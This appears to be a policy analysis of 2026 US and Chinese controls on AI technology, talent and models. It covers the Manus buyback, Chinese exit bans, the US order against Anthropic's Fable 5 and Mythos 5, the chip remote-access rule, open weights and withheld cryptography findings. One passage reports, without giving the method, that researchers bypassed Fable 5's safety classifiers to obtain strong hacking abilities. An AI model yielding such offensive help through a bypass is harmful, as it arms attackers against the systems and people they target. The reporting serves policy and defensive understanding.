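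Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by 12 June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, and it has been independent again since 1 September, as Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports. Benchmark chose not to join the buyback, according to a Financial Times report summarised in DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus*. Manus therefore probably has more Chinese owners now than before Meta bought it. The order could reverse the sale, but it could not erase whatever Meta's engineers had learned about the product in five months.

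New rules on Chinese investment abroad, known as Order 837, make the route through Singapore riskier. They cover technology, data, staff sent abroad, technical guidance and training, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*. Rajah & Tann Asia, a law firm, says the rules add no new export licence but stop companies from structuring deals to avoid the existing ones.

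### Limits on travel

The official rule on travel is State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated export control, technology trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the article last between six months and three years, but this one has no fixed term. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the ban exists to protect security, officials could use that exception often.

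AFP called the restrictions "sweeping" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the provision more narrowly and say nobody may be barred from leaving the country merely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control information, thinks a threat to national security can be enough to bar someone from leaving, even without a breach of export law. The provision's wording supports Song and Guan's reading because it requires a violation of some regulation, though "other regulations" could cover a great many. Even they advise AI researchers to check before a trip whether their knowledge is controlled, and to keep a record of the check.

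Press reports describe broader travel restrictions. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that China had been limiting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule requires such permission. If the reports are right, the practice began months before Order 841 and restricts people because of their jobs. Song and Guan read the order as not allowing restrictions on that basis.

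Accounts of the Manus founders differ in the same way. BISI says officials summoned two of them to Beijing in March and barred them from leaving. Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, says officials advised them not to leave but imposed no formal ban. The commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Such advice may constrain a founder with a company and relatives in China almost as much as an order would.

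### How the Chinese tools compare with the American ones

| Tool | What triggers it | What outsiders can see | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A controlled item or technology going abroad or to a foreign person | The list, but not licence decisions or is-informed letters | Anyone who holds the item |
| Chinese export catalogue | A listed technology leaving China | The list, but not most decisions | Exporters of Chinese technology |
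| CFIUS | A foreign stake in an American business | Little, unless the president blocks the deal | Buyer and seller |
| Chinese investment review | Foreign control of a sensitive business with roots in China | One line, in the Manus case | Buyer and seller, even if both are abroad |
| US visa limits | Ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion | The policy, but no list of the organisations | Chinese citizens who want to enter |
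| Order 841 | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | The rule, but not always the reasons for a ban | Chinese citizens who want to leave |
| Reported travel approvals | A job at an important AI company, or a family tie | Nothing official | AI staff, founders and some relatives |

Chambers considers the American process much more open, and contrasts the one-line Manus decision with the committee report and Supreme Court judgment in the TikTok case. But the TikTok case makes the American system look more open than it is, because that ban needed an act of Congress. Washington's is-informed letters can be as private as anything Beijing has sent. The more reliable difference is that Americans can often take the government to court. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that even a company blocked by the president after a CFIUS review is entitled to see the unclassified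 evidence against it.

American rules mostly keep foreigners from entering the country or learning about controlled technology, while China's travel limits restrict its own citizens from going abroad. An AI engineer in Hangzhou could therefore need permission from both governments to attend a conference in California.

### Beijing's reasons, and its open models

Some of these limits are plainly a response to US policy. The entry on recommendation algorithms appeared about three weeks after President Trump's first order against TikTok. The Export Control Law lets China take "equivalent measures" against a country that abuses export controls (China Justice Observer, 2020). According to The Jerusalem Post, Order 837 also lets China ban foreign companies from trading with it if their home country restricts Chinese investment.

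But American measures seem to explain when Beijing used some of its powers better than why it wanted them. The catalogue dates from 2001, and China's cabinet sent the legislature a draft of the Export Control Law in June 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020). The draft came a year before Congress passed its own law on emerging technologies and five years before the main chip controls. The Manus decision also makes sense without any American provocation. Chambers defends it as protection for an industry whose best start-ups might otherwise use Chinese talent and cheap electricity to grow, then sell themselves to large American companies.

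China guards know-how this closely even though Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models. Published weights reveal neither the training data nor the failed experiments, and a newer model usually makes them obsolete within months. The team that can build the next model is more valuable, and the data that comes from using it may be too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued in March 2026, in a paper quoted by longform.social's *China's use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026), that open models help Chinese factories adopt AI and so collect industrial data that nobody else has. On that view, China gains by spreading the models while keeping the people and the data. But Chinese companies also publish some of their know-how, and American researchers probably learned more from DeepSeek's papers than they would from talking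 to one of its engineers.

The travel limits could also drive away some of the talent they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. A founder in Beijing who hopes to sell a company to an American buyer also has good reason to leave before writing any code, while officials still have no project to review.

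## The June 2026 order against two AI models and the rules that followed

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. American officials gave little explanation for the order, and Chinese officials had given none when they blocked the sale of Manus less than seven weeks earlier, in April.

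### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two products, which the company released on 9 June, share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that block answers to requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend software against attack.

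The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An internet address may show that an engineer is in Boston, but not whether she is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visitor on a work visa. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

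| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks under way about others |

Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the letter of 26 June quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that keeping them away from the models might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Mayer Brown reports that on the same day, another AI developer released its new models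 to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, so officials could evidently get a similar result without an order.

On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

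### The government's reasons and the company's reply

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the administration, the method gave users the full hacking abilities of the more powerful product, and Anthropic dismissed the first warnings. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Officials had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government.

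Anthropic replied that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow problem, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known software flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

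Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, the order did not deny China any capability that Amazon had demonstrated. But the tests do not show what else a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5 with the same method, which may have been what worried officials. The Next Web mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5 in this way, though only anonymous sources support it.

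Anthropic's long quarrel with the administration made the order look suspicious. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and used export law because it knew Anthropic would have to shut the model down completely. One official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. This supports Transformer's reading, since a control aimed only at foreigners would not need to keep Americans from using the model.

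Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for the severity of such failures. Its first criterion is how much a failure lets an attacker do beyond what is already possible with existing tools, including weaker models. This is close to the foreign availability test, and on Anthropic's evidence the June failure would have scored low.

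*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal shows such a restriction is hard to sustain while others offer comparable abilities. That may have been one reason for the reversal, but officials also got the repair they said they had wanted from the start, along with several promises. The order may therefore have worked better as leverage over an American company than as a barrier to foreign ones.

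### The two provisions in the letter

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of section 1758 of the 2018 export control law, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. BIS had struggled for nearly eight years to specify which AI methods warranted such controls. Lutnick avoided that problem by naming two products in his letter. But Congress told officials to consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology before identifying it under section 1758. If a court applied that test to interim controls too, Anthropic's results with Kimi K2.7 would weaken the government's case.

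The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk. The order's scope is harder to justify, because it covered a hospital in Toronto and Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, whatever they meant to do with the models. Mayer Brown calls this scope unprecedented. The government could answer that a hostile intelligence service may use a front company in a friendly country. That is a fair reason to check customers, but it does little to justify excluding employees whom Anthropic had already vetted.

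### Whether a model is technology and an answer is a release

A licence requirement has to apply to an item. Mayer Brown says Commerce would be treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. Information counts as technology only if it is necessary for some item, and the letter did not identify one. Harvard Law Review suggests Fable 5 might also fall under the exclusion for widely available software. This seems doubtful because the exclusion depends on free distribution. Hundreds of millions of people may have been able to use the model, but nobody could download it or pass it on.

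Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, separated three things the government might want to control. The table gives an argument for controlling each and the main difficulty with it. The distillation argument in the last row comes from the Harvard Law Review.

| Possible object of control | Why export law might cover it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are the clearest example of technology | They stay on the company's servers, so a control would affect foreign employees but not customers |
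| Dangerous answers | An answer might contain information necessary for a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Most answers contain nothing of the kind, and the letter did not mention them |
| Any use of the model | Customers can copy some of its abilities by distillation | BIS has not traditionally treated the use of online software as an export |

Even if the model is technology, the controls apply only if someone exports it. An export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a release that reveals the technology. Harvard Law Review argues that a customer who types a question and receives text learns nothing controlled, because the customer never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

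Commerce could reply that distillation reveals a great deal. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities by collecting millions of answers. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a skilled programmer laboriously works back from a program's object code to something like its source code. The deemed export rule still leaves out object code, so running a program does not count as a release. By the Review's reasoning, asking a model a question should not count as one just because distillation is possible.

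The comparison is weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But Anthropic sent those customers only answers and kept the program on its servers, so the government would still have to explain what Anthropic had exported. The distillation argument also justifies much less than the order required. It might support a limit on customers who send hundreds of thousands of questions, but someone who asks for help with one spreadsheet cannot copy a model from the answers.

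Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" because of the argument about the models' answers. If an answer contains technology, the customer receives that technology, so it has clearly been released. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models and did not specify any controlled items that their answers would help develop. Most of the answers did not yet exist, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

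Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review disagree less than this suggests. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he was assessing powers the government might have used. He also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and said officials could defend a ban on all foreign users only by showing that the safeguards did not work. Harvard Law Review has the better argument about the letter Lutnick sent. A letter that listed particular kinds of answers and the controlled items they help to make would be harder to challenge.

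### Earlier opinions on cloud software and a bill on remote access

BIS had taken the opposite position on online software for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a foreign customer's remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. For example, an accountant in Lyon who uses a tax program on a server in Virginia receives her client's tax bill but not the program. Mayer Brown reports that companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June. BIS may change its position, but other companies can learn little about the new one from a confidential letter to a single company.

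In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is good evidence of what House members believed in 2026 but weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, officials would still have to show that Fable 5 was an item they could control.

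Sanctions law is another possible route. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the emergency powers behind most sanctions do not extend to "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The Legion LegalTech suit and the cost to customers

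An Anthropic customer was the first company to test these arguments in court. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had employees in Canada. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had relied on it to build and run its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026).

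Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 law and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger usually has to show that officials had no power to act or violated the Constitution. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, and it is unclear whether the case survived. Courts generally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the government is likely to issue it again. Legion could point out that nothing prevents another such letter. If the court dismissed the case anyway, the legality of the June order would remain undecided.

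The uncertainty affects companies that never deal with Anthropic's customers abroad. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that a business might have to control every internal tool that passes requests to a restricted model. For example, if a bank in Chicago built Fable 5 into its help desk, an Indian analyst on a work visa might receive a deemed export by asking it about a spreadsheet error. The bank would need to know which of its programs call the model and which of its staff are foreign persons.

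Allied governments also lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that advanced models are becoming part of national cyber defence, so a country that rents them from America now has a security problem. Few countries can solve it by training their own, because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, local control over the computers that run models, and open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American order meant to keep AI capabilities from China could win customers for Chinese developers.

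### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies can train models on American chips without importing any, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, places a licence requirement on the chips instead of declaring such use an export. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

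The rule calls these "super intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. The Treasury's October proposal on investment uses the new term for the same reason.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. For a single chip, that measure is

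trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. About 758 H100s reach the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about four months, but would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. The rule still lets Chinese companies use rented chips for ordinary commercial work and to train fairly capable models, but makes it much harder to train the largest ones.

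Suppose an operator in Norway has 1,000 H100s, with a combined score of about 15.8 million. It may rent them all to Norwegian banks without a licence, but it needs one if it later rents them all to Alibaba. The chips have not moved, but the rule also covers a change in how they are used. Renting Alibaba 700 of them, with a combined score of about 11.1 million, does not require a licence. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work as one, so the operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a single cluster between two buildings. Operators that already provided Chinese companies with more than the rule allows without a licence have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

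Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for commercial recommendation systems, which BIS does not consider a comparable threat. China, by contrast, has restricted the export of recommendation algorithms since 2020. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

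The rule's legal basis is firmer than that of the June order, because chips are physical goods on the control list and BIS has long controlled what buyers do with them. Morrison Foerster still considers some of BIS's claims contestable, particularly those about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. The rule is aimed at data centres abroad, so the new requirement doesn't seem to cover Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States, since those chips have never been exported. Covering such rentals would probably take legislation like the Remote Access Security Act.

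The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and deleted 4E091, the entry for the weights of very large closed models. Rozenshtein thought that weights fitted export law best, but they no longer have their own entry. The only models that officials have restricted are the hosted models covered by the June order, which fit export law badly. BIS can still send a company a letter about weights, but there is no published threshold to help the company predict when it will.

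### Open weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have been useless, because anyone with enough chips could already have been running a copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because a large model needs many of them to serve many users, but running a single copy for one attack takes far fewer.

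Most of the argument in 2026 was about Chinese models. American export law cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing them, but Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested restricting the models in retaliation for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Several signatories profit when open models spread. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

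An essay in Just Security makes a related argument against restricting American open models. It argues that most universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to train a large model and will build on a free one. If American companies stop offering free models, these users will adopt Chinese ones, and China's progress will not slow. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a mistake but objects to exempting open models from safety requirements, because their ordinary use also carries risks that a developer can foresee.

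British and American government testers have measured how well such a model would serve a hacker as a substitute. Their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, was published on 23 July, three weeks after Fable 5 came back. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so the practical difference for a criminal may be smaller than these scores suggest.

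### Whether weights are speech

Restrictions on publishing weights also raise the constitutional question from the encryption cases. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit treated source code as expression because programmers write it partly for other people to read. People don't read model weights, which can consist of a trillion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

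An essay in Lawfare takes the other side, arguing that a language model is itself a form of "pure speech" because developers make it from human expression and it models expressive activity. On this view, courts should apply their strictest test to laws that restrict it. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, questions this because it is hard to say whose speech a model's answer is. ChatGPT could name Paul as the best Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI held that opinion. The second essay still accepts that some laws on model weights or answers could be unconstitutional.

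How officials decide may matter more than who speaks. Mark and Scher regard limits on releasing open models, or on customers' access to hosted ones, as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it uncertain whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because such protections are useful even if a court later decides that no speech was involved. The Ninth Circuit had objected to vague standards and the lack of deadlines and judicial review. A licensing system that corrected these faults would also have spared Anthropic a letter without detailed reasons and given Legion a clearer way to challenge it.

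### Findings that the developers withheld

In December 2026 two companies kept important knowledge secret without any published export order. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

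Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after American officials briefed it (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and other businesses use online, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Bloomingbit (December 2026).

If The New York Times is right, the secrecy was partly the NSA's idea. The agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team in contact with it (Digg, December 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies announced no pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. The reported request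 went further than the arrangement of the early 1980s, when cryptographers agreed to show the NSA their papers before publication.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) objects to slowing down. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports this view, because two competitors found weaknesses separately. A third developer with a strong enough model might do the same, and a pause in California would not affect a developer in Hangzhou.

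Withholding the details for a while is easier to defend than pausing the research. Most controls on AI knowledge are meant to cause a delay, with no plan for using it. Here, banks, governments and software companies can use the delay to replace the vulnerable algorithms, and they can do so without knowing the attack if they know which algorithms to replace. But the researchers who design and test replacements need to understand what went wrong. If only two companies and a few agencies know, most cryptographers cannot check whether other systems have the same weakness.
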